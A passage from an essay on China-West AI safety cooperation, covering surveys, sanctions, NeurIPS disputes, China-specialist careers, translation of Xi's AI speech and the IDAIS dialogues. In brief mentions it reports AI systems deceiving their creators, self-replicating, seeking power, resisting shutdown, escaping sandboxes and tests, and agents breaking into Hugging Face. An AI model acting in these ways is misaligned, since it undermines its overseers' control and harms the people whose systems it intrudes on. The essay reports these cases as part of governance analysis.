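Younas also argues that the picture of AI as a dangerous new species is mainly Western, and that Confucian, Islamic and other traditions have calmer ways to think about powerful newcomers. This may be true of the traditions, but it is misleading as a description of living Chinese experts. Zeng Yi, for example, has warned about human extinction.

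### Who can read whom

In 2017 Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Baidu, said that Chinese researchers usually know English and can follow all the work published in it, while English speakers are much less likely to have access to work within the Chinese AI community. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who quote him, cite a book on AI strategy from Tencent's research institute that received relatively little coverage in English, although it analyses ethics, governance and social effects in depth. They add that widely repeated American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

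The gap is smallest for technical papers, because the leading conferences publish in English and Chinese researchers write for them. A Western engineer can read DeepSeek's reports without help. She is more likely to miss related Chinese-language material, such as a developer's lecture on what went wrong, a draft standard open for comment for a few weeks, or an argument among professors on WeChat. Machine translation has made such material much easier to read, but it doesn't help her find it. WeChat keeps most posts out of outside search engines, and the most candid discussion often takes place in private groups that people can join only through an existing member.

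Chinese researchers who read English may not understand the West either. English-language discussion of AI is mostly American, so reading a lot of it may make them even more inclined to equate the United States with the West. Many Asian scholars are also not fluent in English, as the 2020 paper points out, and those who attend international meetings probably speak it best.

### Hopes and fears in the surveys

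Surveys consistently find more optimism about AI in China than in the United States. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, in a poll presented by Stanford HAI. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half in either country said these products made them nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

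This year's surveys show the same difference. Ipsos (2026) found that 77% of respondents in China expected that greater use of AI would improve the economy. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found that young Americans are among the most anxious in the world about AI, while young Chinese people are far less anxious.

These results vary too much within Asia to fit an East-West divide. The Japanese are less excited about AI than their neighbours but also less nervous, so a Western researcher who expects them to share China's enthusiasm will be wrong. India was fairly optimistic, with 65% expecting economic gains in 2026, but a year earlier nervousness there had risen by 14 percentage points, the most of any country in the survey. In Australia, 36% were excited and 67% nervous.

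The Chinese survey results are also less reliable than they look. Stanford HAI cautions, in discussing a separate survey of 47 countries, that online polls in emerging economies can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Ipsos also recruits online, so its Chinese respondents probably have better jobs and more experience with AI than the average person in China. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the differences between countries in the 47-country survey remained after controlling for age and education. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes, and an online questionnaire can't be used to measure how many do.

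Opinion within a country can vary as much as opinion between countries. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked American adults and US-based AI experts about the effects of AI over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 69% expected a positive effect on the economy, compared with 21% of the public. For the effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%. On the economy, the American experts are closer to the Chinese public than to the American public, although Pew and Ipsos worded their questions differently. American and Chinese researchers may therefore have much more similar expectations than the national averages imply.

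In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, who may go on to work in AI. 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed. The students were also less willing than Americans to support a pause in AI development. The Jamestown Foundation, which published the results, compares them with two American polls from 2023, in which 51% and about 60% of respondents supported a pause.

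That comparison mixes national differences with differences in age and education, because it sets students at China's most selective universities against American adults in general. Elite American students might also be keener on AI than their parents. In a discussion of the online version of *Survey*, one of the researchers explained that they had translated questions from Western polls to compare the answers directly, but conceded that there was far less data from China. Using the same questions doesn't correct for the differences in age and education between the two samples.

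None of these polls surveyed Chinese AI researchers, so claims about what they fear rest on their papers, speeches and private conversations. Those who speak in public are mostly senior, and many hold positions close to the state. Junior engineers at companies like Alibaba may be more worried than their directors, or less worried. An anonymous survey would be a cheap way to find out, if their employers and the authorities allowed it.

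Trust in governments differs more predictably. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China about who should have a say over AI. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least. This is compatible with Stanford HAI's report that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country, because Americans may trust Beijing even less. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China.

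Li's result counts against the idea that greater familiarity would solve the problem. An American who distrusts Beijing on AI may misunderstand social credit scores, but she may also dislike one-party rule, and a better description of China's institutions would not change that.

### Visas, blacklists and the law on foreign non-profits

Unpredictable American visa policy has made it risky for a young Chinese researcher to plan a five-year doctorate or a career in the United States. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student and exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that help the Chinese military use civilian technology. In May 2025 the State Department announced it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in sensitive fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

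Researchers already in America had reasons to worry too. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to counter economic espionage, from November 2018 to February 2022. The Wire China writes that the programme ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, the people best placed to work with colleagues in both countries.

Since 2007, Britain has required many foreign postgraduates, including Chinese ones, to get a security certificate before studying certain subjects with military uses. In 2021 the government extended the requirement to researchers. The requirement can cover work on AI. It is a smaller obstacle than a ban, but a student waiting for a certificate may miss the start of a course, and a supervisor with one free place may prefer someone who doesn't need a certificate.

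The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. The US government added Huawei in May 2019, the facial recognition software makers SenseTime and Megvii in October 2019, Z.ai in January 2025 and BAAI in March 2025. The last two additions affect AI safety most directly, because both organisations take part in international exchanges on it.

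The list still allows conversation, and American export rules exempt published research, so an American can cite a BAAI paper or give a talk at its conference. But sending unpublished software or technical data to a listed organisation may require a licence. This is unfortunate for safety work, because some of it is too dangerous to publish. A researcher can safely publish a method for making a chatbot more polite, but she should only privately share a good set of questions for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

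The United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls make it harder for researchers to repeat one another's experiments, since a Chinese university may be unable to afford a test that takes a day on a large American cluster. The Wire China reports that Washington has also curbed private investment in Chinese AI startups and restricted joint research with Chinese organisations.

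These measures are hard to explain as misunderstandings. Washington said it listed SenseTime and Megvii for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Beijing rejects the charge, but the dispute is about human rights, and a better translation of either government's position would only make the disagreement clearer. The chip controls rest on a judgement that the chips would help China's army. American officials might be wrong about how much, but the two countries are still rivals.

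China restricts contact as well. Its law on foreign non-profits, in effect since January 2017, makes the police their main supervisor. A foreign group that wants an office must first find an approved Chinese sponsor, usually a government body, and then register with the police. A group without an office can run only temporary activities, through a Chinese partner that files them with the authorities. A safety organisation from California can therefore hold a workshop with a Chinese university, but it can't open an office in Beijing and pay students to study deceptive models without registering. Finding a sponsor may be harder than doing the paperwork, since few officials gain anything by sponsoring an unfamiliar foreign group.

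Researchers are often more cautious than the law requires. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. An anonymous professor at a large American public university said that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". He also finds it very hard to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Better jobs in China could partly explain the shortage, but students may also have noticed how cautious American professors have become.

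### Two disputes at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is one of the few places where large numbers of Chinese and Western AI researchers still meet. In 2025 Chinese institutions overtook American ones in papers there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. Two disputes at the conference show what an apology can repair.

On 13 December 2024, MIT professor Rosalind Picard gave a keynote talk with a slide about a Chinese student whom a top university had allegedly expelled for using AI. The slide quoted the student as saying that nobody at school had taught morals or values, and Picard had added a note that most Chinese people she knew were honest. An audience member pointed out that she had not mentioned nationality in any other example and asked her to remove it. The slide spread on social media and drew accusations of racial bias, according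 to *Prof. Rosalind Picard apologizes for comments at the 2024 NeurIPS conference* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

In NeurIPS's *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024), the organisers said that Picard had broken the code of conduct by needlessly singling out Chinese scholars. In *Dr. Rosalind Picard’s Apology to the NeurIPS Community*, Picard called the student's nationality irrelevant to her point and said she had removed it from the slide. Two student groups at MIT were not satisfied, and their open letter gathered 1,166 signatures. On 18 December, Picard issued a longer statement, published as MIT Media Lab's *NeurIPS* (2024). She acknowledged the harm of stereotyping and mentioned that people had since told her that Chinese researchers made most of the AI submissions.

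This incident fits the 2020 argument well. Picard had no dispute with China over values or policy. She repeated a stereotype in front of the people it described, they told her so, and she withdrew it within five days. It isn't known whether the students who signed the letter felt differently about the conference afterwards.

The second dispute began on 23 March 2026, when NeurIPS published its handbook for authors. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the handbook said the conference could not accept papers from anyone on a particular American sanctions list or affiliated with a listed organisation. NeurIPS later said it had meant only this list, which targets groups such as terrorists and drug traffickers, but the handbook linked to a government tool that covers many more restrictions.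 The Standard reported that the policy effectively shut out Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and The Wire China also names the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

Chinese scientific societies reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. The Chinese Association of Automation followed a day later. On 27 March NeurIPS apologised and corrected the link. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations.

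The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, announced its own measures the same day and kept them in place after the apology. Under its *Statement* (2026), CAST no longer pays for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 or accepts the conference's papers as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. The penalty is narrower than some news reports suggested, because CAST still recognises the academic influence of such papers if the relevant Chinese society has evaluated them fairly. But the measures may also affect researchers' decisions to submit. A Chinese scientist who has helped run the review process told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to, for fear that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

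Language probably made the quarrel worse. NeurIPS apologised on its website and on X, which China blocks. An article from a CAST-affiliated account attacked the conference on WeChat, and a Chinese member of the organising committee argued on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu that researchers can't always tie their fate to rules other people write. Someone who followed only one side's platforms would have missed what the other side said.

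NeurIPS described this as a misunderstanding, and the organisers corrected it after four days. The correction didn't end the affair, because misunderstanding was not the main problem. Chinese researchers had learned that a foundation in California has to obey American sanctions law, and that Washington can add a university or company to a list whenever it chooses. The current handbook of NeurIPS (2026) doesn't reassure them much. Its "Institutional Eligibility" section is a single line referring authors to US State Department guidelines, so a researcher at Huawei still has to work out for herself whether she may submit.

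The conference has followed one recommendation of the 2020 paper, intentionally or not. It will hold its main meeting in Sydney in December 2026, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris, so a Chinese author can attend without an American visa. The foundation isn't moving, however, so the same sanctions law will apply in Sydney.

Ren, who was the conference's communications chair in 2025, says that individuals and even organisations are "at the mercy of international politics and governments". Chinese scientific bodies have responded to this vulnerability by asking the organisers of domestic AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. If they attract the best Chinese work, and some of it appears only in Chinese, Western researchers will no longer be able to rely on their Chinese counterparts to translate it.

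## What does a person who knows both cultures add?

If Chinese researchers stop translating their work for foreigners, someone abroad will have to read it in Chinese. In February 2018, Ben Todd and Brian Tse of 80,000 Hours urged people in effective altruism to learn to do this. Their guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, put "China specialists" on the nonprofit's list of priority careers but advised against trying to win over the Chinese public. Tse now runs Concordia AI.

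### The 2018 advice

Todd and Tse guessed that the movement needed at least 10 people with good knowledge of China, meaning three or more years spent living there or studying its part in global problems. Four might cover AI, two biological risks and two foreign relations. Not everyone who started would reach that level, so they thought 30 or more people could reasonably try. The specialists would do research, work on China policy in government, and advise Western groups on how to deal with Chinese ones.

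They opposed mass outreach mainly because a first message is hard to take back, since old articles stay online and first impressions change slowly. 80,000 Hours had learned this at home, where many people still thought it was mostly about earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), even though it had said many times that this usually wasn't the best option.

In China a bad first impression could also end the work. The government is often wary of private groups that seek change from below, and Todd and Tse considered a blacklisting nearly irreversible. Even a perfect translation of the English materials would have been a poor introduction, because many of them urged readers to give to charities in Africa. Few Chinese donors give abroad, and foreign nonprofits aren't allowed to raise money in China.

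The first Chinese name for effective altruism, *youxiao lita zhuyi* (有效利他主义), was a word-for-word translation that sounded foreign. Its term for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice. *Zhuyi* is also the "-ism" in the Chinese words for socialism and Marxism, so the name sounded like a political ideology, which was awkward for a foreign movement in a country where one party supervises ideology.

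One candidate translation of "existential risk" was *shengcun weiji* (生存危机), literally "survival crisis". It differs by one character from *shenghua weiji* (生化危机), the Chinese title of the zombie game Resident Evil. A scientist who used the term in front of officials might have struggled to be taken seriously.

Todd and Tse suggested drawing on Chinese thinkers, since Chinese writing uses historical references and quotations much more than Western writing does. A Chinese text might quote Mozi, who argued around 400 BCE for universal concern (*jian'ai*, 兼愛) towards all people, instead of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism. The suggestion is good but needs care, because Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, attacked Mozi for this doctrine and said it amounted to having no father. An educated Chinese reader may remember the attack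 along with the doctrine.

### Which reasons still hold

The case against mass outreach is still strong for effective altruism, but weaker for AI safety. In 2018, a foreign group might have given many Chinese readers their first idea of what losing control of AI means. By summer 2026, Xi Jinping had spoken publicly about that risk, so a clumsy foreign article could no longer set readers' first impression, though it could still make the concern seem foreign.

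Blacklisting is at least as serious a danger as before. China's law on foreign nonprofits remains in force, and the United States has blacklisted several Chinese AI organisations since 2018, so a group that works in both countries now risks offending both governments. The complaint about English materials matters less, because Chinese researchers now write dozens of safety papers a month. ChinaTalk's account of penniless independent researchers in Beijing casts doubt on Todd and Tse's further claim that understanding was scarcer than funding, but foreign donors can do little to help while the Chinese government restricts their money.

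The description of the ideal candidate is the most outdated part of the guide. It recommends the career to people with an interest in China and humanities skills, and directs people with strong quantitative skills towards technical research. But much of the current material is technical, and someone who doesn't understand how an AI agent escapes from a sandbox can't explain it in either language. 80,000 Hours now advises many people to build another skill first, such as research or policy work, and to learn about China later. Alex Colville has both technical skills and knowledge of China. According to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, he was based in Beijing as a staff writer from 2019 to 2022 and has a background in coding from a data journalism programme at Columbia University.

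### Terms, documents, people and reactions

Chinese agencies publish English versions of many important texts, but the English sometimes differs in substance from the Chinese. *What is Lost in Translation?* (Mokry, 2022) compared the Chinese and English versions of 91 Chinese foreign policy statements and found both minor and substantive differences. AI policy has the same problem. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi promised developing countries "5,000 opportunities in AI training and seminar programs" over five years (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) points out that the Chinese word, *ming'e* (名额), seems to mean places for 5,000 people, not 5,000 courses. That would be about 1,000 people a year for the whole developing world.

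In the official English version, Xi also said that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese uses a stock phrase that gives development and *anquan* equal weight, so a reader of the English would wrongly think that Xi had put safety first. Sheehan, a specialist, noticed the phrase but mistranslated it in his own note as equal emphasis on "safety and security", which also leaves out development. He had asked his readers for corrections.

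A specialist can also judge how much weight a phrase carries by tracing where it came from. Xi said in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control. Sheehan believes this wording first appeared in 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee that advises the science ministry. It reappeared in 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi personally backed. The experts' language had been spreading to higher levels of the political system for five years, but someone who first saw the phrase in 2026 might report a sudden change in position.

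The same knowledge can keep a reader from reading too much into a phrase. Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems. Sheehan warns that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mostly with forbidden content, along with some data security, cybersecurity and tampering with models. A Western safety researcher who heard Xi's phrase might instead picture drills for a runaway model.

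Reaching the right people depends on knowing what each institution can do. In Graylin and colleagues' report on the Shanghai conference, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that Shanghai AI Lab builds tools for testing models, including OpenCompass, which covers hundreds of benchmarks. He says that Tsinghua's governance institute and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing work on international standards and on which risks to test for. A foreign team that wants to compare test methods should therefore start with the Shanghai lab. A team that wants someone to delay a dangerous release should look elsewhere, because Triolo found little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

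Even the choice of conference can matter. The city of Shanghai runs WAIC, and the foreign ministry handles its international side. The CAC, China's main AI regulator, has run the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen from the start. Sheehan thinks bureaucratic rivalry affects how ministries take part in each. A group that wants to meet the CAC might do better in Wuzhen.

At the first Wuzhen conference, in 2014, the organisers badly misjudged their foreign audience. They pushed a "Wuzhen Declaration" under the doors of participants' hotel rooms during the night, and anyone who hadn't formally objected by morning would count as a signatory. The foreign guests protested strongly and the organisers dropped the plan. Someone who knew Western conferences could have warned them that people would object to the method whatever the text contained.

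Such predictions are hard to get right in advance. Alvin Wang Graylin returned from Shanghai in July 2026 expecting that proposals about loss of control would probably make no progress with Chinese regulators, and that joint work against criminals and other bad actors in cyber, biology and chemistry had better prospects. Two months later TC260 listed models that resist shutdown and break out of tests among the risks of AI, and a senior CAC official called for vigilance against them. This counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, since an official can worry about a danger and still reject an American proposal to deal with it. Triolo, who attended the same conference, believed that Chinese thinking on safety had already changed a great deal.

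### "Open source and openness"

Many foreigners listened to Xi's speech to learn whether China would keep letting its companies publish the weights of their best models. Several news organisations thought he had said yes. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* describes Xi as urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, and Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) describes it as the opportunity of open models. Colville writes in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* that the *Wall Street Journal* also took the speech as an endorsement of open-source models.

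Even a reader who knows no Chinese can tell that part of this reading is wrong. In the official English text, Xi describes AI as a new engine of growth that is moving from the digital world into the physical one, and asks countries to seize "this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The opportunity is the rise of AI, and open source is one of several things to encourage while that opportunity lasts.

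Xi's words were *kaiyuan kaifang* (开源开放), which Colville identifies as a four-character political slogan. It dates from 2017, when it appeared along with China's first official AI policy document. Before ChatGPT, state media used it for cloud computing, data sets and other things, and in March 2026 Xinhua used it for the design of AI chips. Colville adds that Chinese doesn't distinguish open-source software from open-weight models as English-speaking experts now do. He concludes that Xi endorsed openness as a general idea, so China could later withhold its frontier models without contradicting him.

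Colville overstates his case when he writes that Xi did not mention open source as such. Xi used *kaiyuan*, the ordinary Chinese word for it, and Sheehan calls the line a "clear and direct endorsement". But Sheehan doesn't see it as a new commitment, because the 2023 initiative had a very similar line. He would have expected more than one line if the leadership were completely set on open models, which are China's biggest selling point abroad. Xi also began his conclusion with an old saying that the wise adapt to changes. This suggested to Sheehan that the plan could change if the technology did, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

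Other specialists disagree about what China will do next. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains that she thinks Beijing isn't ready to give up open source, because the popularity of Chinese tools is a rare chance to make other countries depend on them. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites Kimi K3 and DeepSeek as evidence that openness is "not merely a political slogan", but says its future depends on whether Chinese companies keep finding it useful. None of them treats Xi's line as a guarantee for frontier models.

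Events around the conference support this caution. Officials had recently discussed the security risks of powerful models with Alibaba and other companies, including possible limits on foreign access, according to The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*. The talks were at an early stage, with no enforcement planned. Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody was pressing them to close their weights. He considers three explanations: they hadn't heard, the government was divided, or the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed weights. The chair's statement from the conference's high-level meeting also left room for closed models. It called an open-source ecosystem an important path but told governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property.

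The newspapers may still have been right about the speech's immediate effect. Alibaba had kept its Qwen-3.7 model closed, but two days after Xi spoke, it announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open. Colville thinks the speech was probably the reason. Sheehan explains that people throughout the Chinese system use Xi's words to advance their own goals, so a vague phrase can have consequences once a company or ministry decides how to use it.

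A foreign safety institute that read the speech carefully, as a statement of current policy rather than a promise, would not count on being able to download every important Chinese model and test it at home. It would also prepare for the day when China's strongest model is closed to foreigners. It would then have to ask the developer for access, and would want to know someone there beforehand.

### Would machine translation have been enough?

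Language models can now translate a Chinese policy document in seconds, which weakens the case for spending years on Mandarin. In an essay that Jeffrey Ding translated for ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, the writer found ChatGPT no better than Google Translate and unreliable on subtle passages, though useful for finding a natural phrase. The models have improved a lot since then, so that evidence is out of date. But *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (2026) still describes four-character idioms and classical sayings as serious problems for machine translation, and Xi's speech has several traditional sayings.

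Readers misread *kaiyuan kaifang* ("open source and openness") because they didn't know how Chinese officials had used the phrase since 2017, and because they were looking for an answer to a question that Xi hadn't addressed. Better translation wouldn't have prevented the mistake, since "open source and openness" is accurate and the official English was available the same day.

In *Lost in Translation*, an essay on the political science blog The Loop, Messingschlager (2025) asks why Western governments keep misjudging Beijing if anyone can translate any document instantly. His examples predate current AI models. Western governments underestimated the scale of mass internment in Xinjiang, misread Beijing's resolve over Hong Kong and were late to notice its drive for self-sufficiency in chips, although Chinese sources had long pointed to all three. His point that translation is not enough applies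 to human linguists as well as machines, since these governments employed many Mandarin speakers.

Some critics go further and blame the experts. According to a 115-page study described in Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, influential China specialists, all proficient in Mandarin, have given Beijing's terms a hawkish slant. In the study's account, they sometimes rely on a few sources, quote them out of context and overlook how ambiguous or theatrical Chinese political language can be. If this is right, a specialist can mislead readers more than machine translation does, because readers have more reason to believe her. Machine translation is a partial remedy, since an editor who doubts a quotation but can't read Chinese can now use it to read the surrounding pages.

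Specialists use AI translation too. When Sheehan wanted to show that the official English had smoothed over Xi's sentence on loss of control, he printed a more literal translation by Claude. Sheehan himself judged that the sentence deserved a second look, and he warned that in Chinese policy "loss of control" sometimes means a factory system going wrong.

A good model with web access might also have given that warning if asked. It can look up who issued a document, what force it has and how state media have used a slogan. This ability is a stronger objection to training specialists than the ability to translate, and the available evidence doesn't settle it, because nobody seems to have compared a specialist with a well-informed outsider using a frontier model. But models learn partly from Chinese state media, so a model may repeat the official explanation of a slogan without noting that it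 is official.

Safe AI Forum names language, scattered regulation and the volume of material among the obstacles. Machines have largely solved the first and can help with the other two. They help much less with tasks that depend on personal trust. For example, an agency deciding whether to meet a foreign delegation wants to know who will be in the room. A specialist's value has therefore probably shifted since 2018, from reading documents to knowing people and asking the right questions.

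### How many specialists are there?

80,000 Hours reached its 2021 estimate of at most around 100 people by guessing that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that less than 10% of them worked on coordination between China and the West. It based the second guess on an October 2021 count at two organisations, GovAI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 staff worked on topics related to China.

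Three of 60 is 5%, which would mean 50 people out of 1,000, not 100. The 60 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people. Both organisations are Western, so the count leaves out everyone at Chinese universities and think tanks. It may also include people who study China without doing anything to improve coordination.

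80,000 Hours has updated other parts of the guide to 2026 but still gives the old count. That figure is good enough to show that there were few such people in 2021, but not how many there are now or whether another would be more useful than an extra engineer working on safety tests.

The nonprofit expects the median person in this career to have little impact, but still recommends the career to people who suit it. To make a large difference, a specialist must be in a position to influence a key decision when it comes up and have the judgement to influence it well. AI must also be as consequential as many people expect, and coordination must be possible but not so easy that it happens anyway. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance, a figure chosen for illustration, all four would hold 24% of the time.

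Two of the conditions depend on the individual, and two are the same for everyone. Training more people makes it more likely that a capable one is in the right place at the right time. But if the US and Chinese governments refuse to coordinate on anything, all the specialists will fail, however many there are. The recommendation therefore rests on a small chance of a very large effect, and on knowledge of China being useful in many other jobs.

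### What it costs the specialist

Learning Chinese is the most predictable expense. In their guide, Todd and Tse estimate six to 18 months of full-time study for conversational Chinese and at least several years for written business Chinese. A typical university course cost $300 to $500 a month, and living in Beijing or Shanghai cost another $1,200. At those prices, which are several years old, 18 months would cost roughly $27,000 to $31,000, not counting lost salary.

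Spending time in China can also keep people out of the jobs where their knowledge would be most useful. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET has suggested that a long stay, or close and continuing contact with Chinese citizens, could make it harder to get an American security clearance, the permission to handle secret information. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might exclude someone from some Western government posts. Working at Z.ai or BAAI could later make it harder for researchers to work with American partners, because both are on US trade lists. The American law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp increase in investigations of researchers with ties to China in early 2025.

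These obstacles don't stop everyone. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1998 and 2005, and became US deputy national security adviser in 2019. The American government's Boren Awards pay future federal employees to study languages abroad, and list China among the preferred countries. 80,000 Hours thinks that former journalists for foreign media will probably have less trouble than people who worked for organisations tied to the Chinese state. The latter group's trouble is a problem for AI safety, because most Chinese institutions that work on it have such ties.

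China has its own restrictions. More than six months of study abroad may disqualify a Chinese citizen from some public jobs, such as police posts. Foreigners who handle sensitive government information run serious legal risks under the State Secrets Law. In March 2021, after the European Union and Britain sanctioned Chinese officials, China banned some European politicians and scholars from entering the country or doing business with it. It also sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, Europe's leading think tank on China. A European expert on China can lose access to the country because of a dispute she had no part in.

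People of Chinese origin face the most suspicion. 80,000 Hours warns that Chinese citizens who want to work as China analysts at American think tanks should weigh the political situation carefully, even if the job needs no security clearance. They may have the best command of both languages and the widest circle of former classmates, but an investigator would ask about those contacts.

At the Shanghai conference, Graylin kept hearing that AI diplomacy lacks a figure like Henry Kissinger, with standing on both sides. Kissinger, who opened American relations with Communist China in 1971, spoke no Chinese. His standing came from his office, and he took advisers who knew China with him to Beijing. A specialist in AI safety may likewise be more useful advising a negotiator than negotiating, provided she can still get the clearance to attend the talks.

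## How do safety organisations work with Chinese researchers?

Chinese and Western safety researchers mostly cooperate without negotiators, by signing joint statements, writing reports together, holding workshops, or working through a local organisation such as Concordia AI. The resulting documents are easy to count, but it is much harder to find out whether they led a laboratory to test or release a model differently.

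### Four dialogues and their statements

Scientists from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023 for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the meeting, which took place the day before Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI.

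Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting with FAR.AI, an American safety research nonprofit, and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum left FAR.AI in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Chinese institutions have since become hosts too. The forum's partners for the 2025 meeting were Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads.

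IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of each statement and most of their employers. The table counts these signatories, treating Fu Ying as a Tsinghua scholar.

| Meeting | Signatories | At Chinese institutions | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
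| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe |

In Beijing the participants replaced a general warning with a list of AI systems they wanted to prohibit: those that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they presented the list the next day to Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI.

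In Venice they turned to enforcement. They wanted developers to show authorities in their own countries that a system would not cross such lines, and asked for more research on ways to verify what developers and states claim about their AI. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, countries could also make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards.

In July 2025 the signatories stated that some existing systems had shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they described several cases. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The red lines also changed, from a ban on systems with certain capabilities, which the scientists had wanted in Beijing, to a ban on certain actions by AI systems, which they wanted in Shanghai.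 The Shanghai rule is easier to comply with. Taken literally, the Beijing rule would now forbid some leading American models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The Chinese signatories are mostly professors and heads of state-backed institutes. Few come from companies. The chief executive of Z.ai and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, Z.ai's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the startup StepFun signed in Shanghai. Among Western signatories, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice. None of the four lists includes anyone from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, so most of the developers whose behaviour the signatories want to change have promised nothing. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, took part in the Shanghai meeting but isn't listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are.

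IDAIS planned a fifth meeting for early 2026 but did not announce a date or place. Many IDAIS participants worked together that May in Singapore, at a scientific exchange on AI safety that produced a joint text. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14, five of whom work at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. All five had attended at least one IDAIS dialogue. They contributed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

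### Did the red lines change anything?

Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 risk framework, written with Concordia AI, is the best candidate for a case where these meetings affected research. Its seven areas include five of the six dangers on the Beijing list, all but power-seeking. The timing also fits, since Zhou first proposed yellow and red lines for AI at the Shanghai conference in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting. Two researchers from his lab signed the Venice statement that September.

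But the lab could also have drawn on the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published, which set their own thresholds. Concordia AI compares the Chinese framework to such frameworks. The Shanghai statement is very unlikely to have influenced the lab's framework, because the lab released it only days after the meeting ended.

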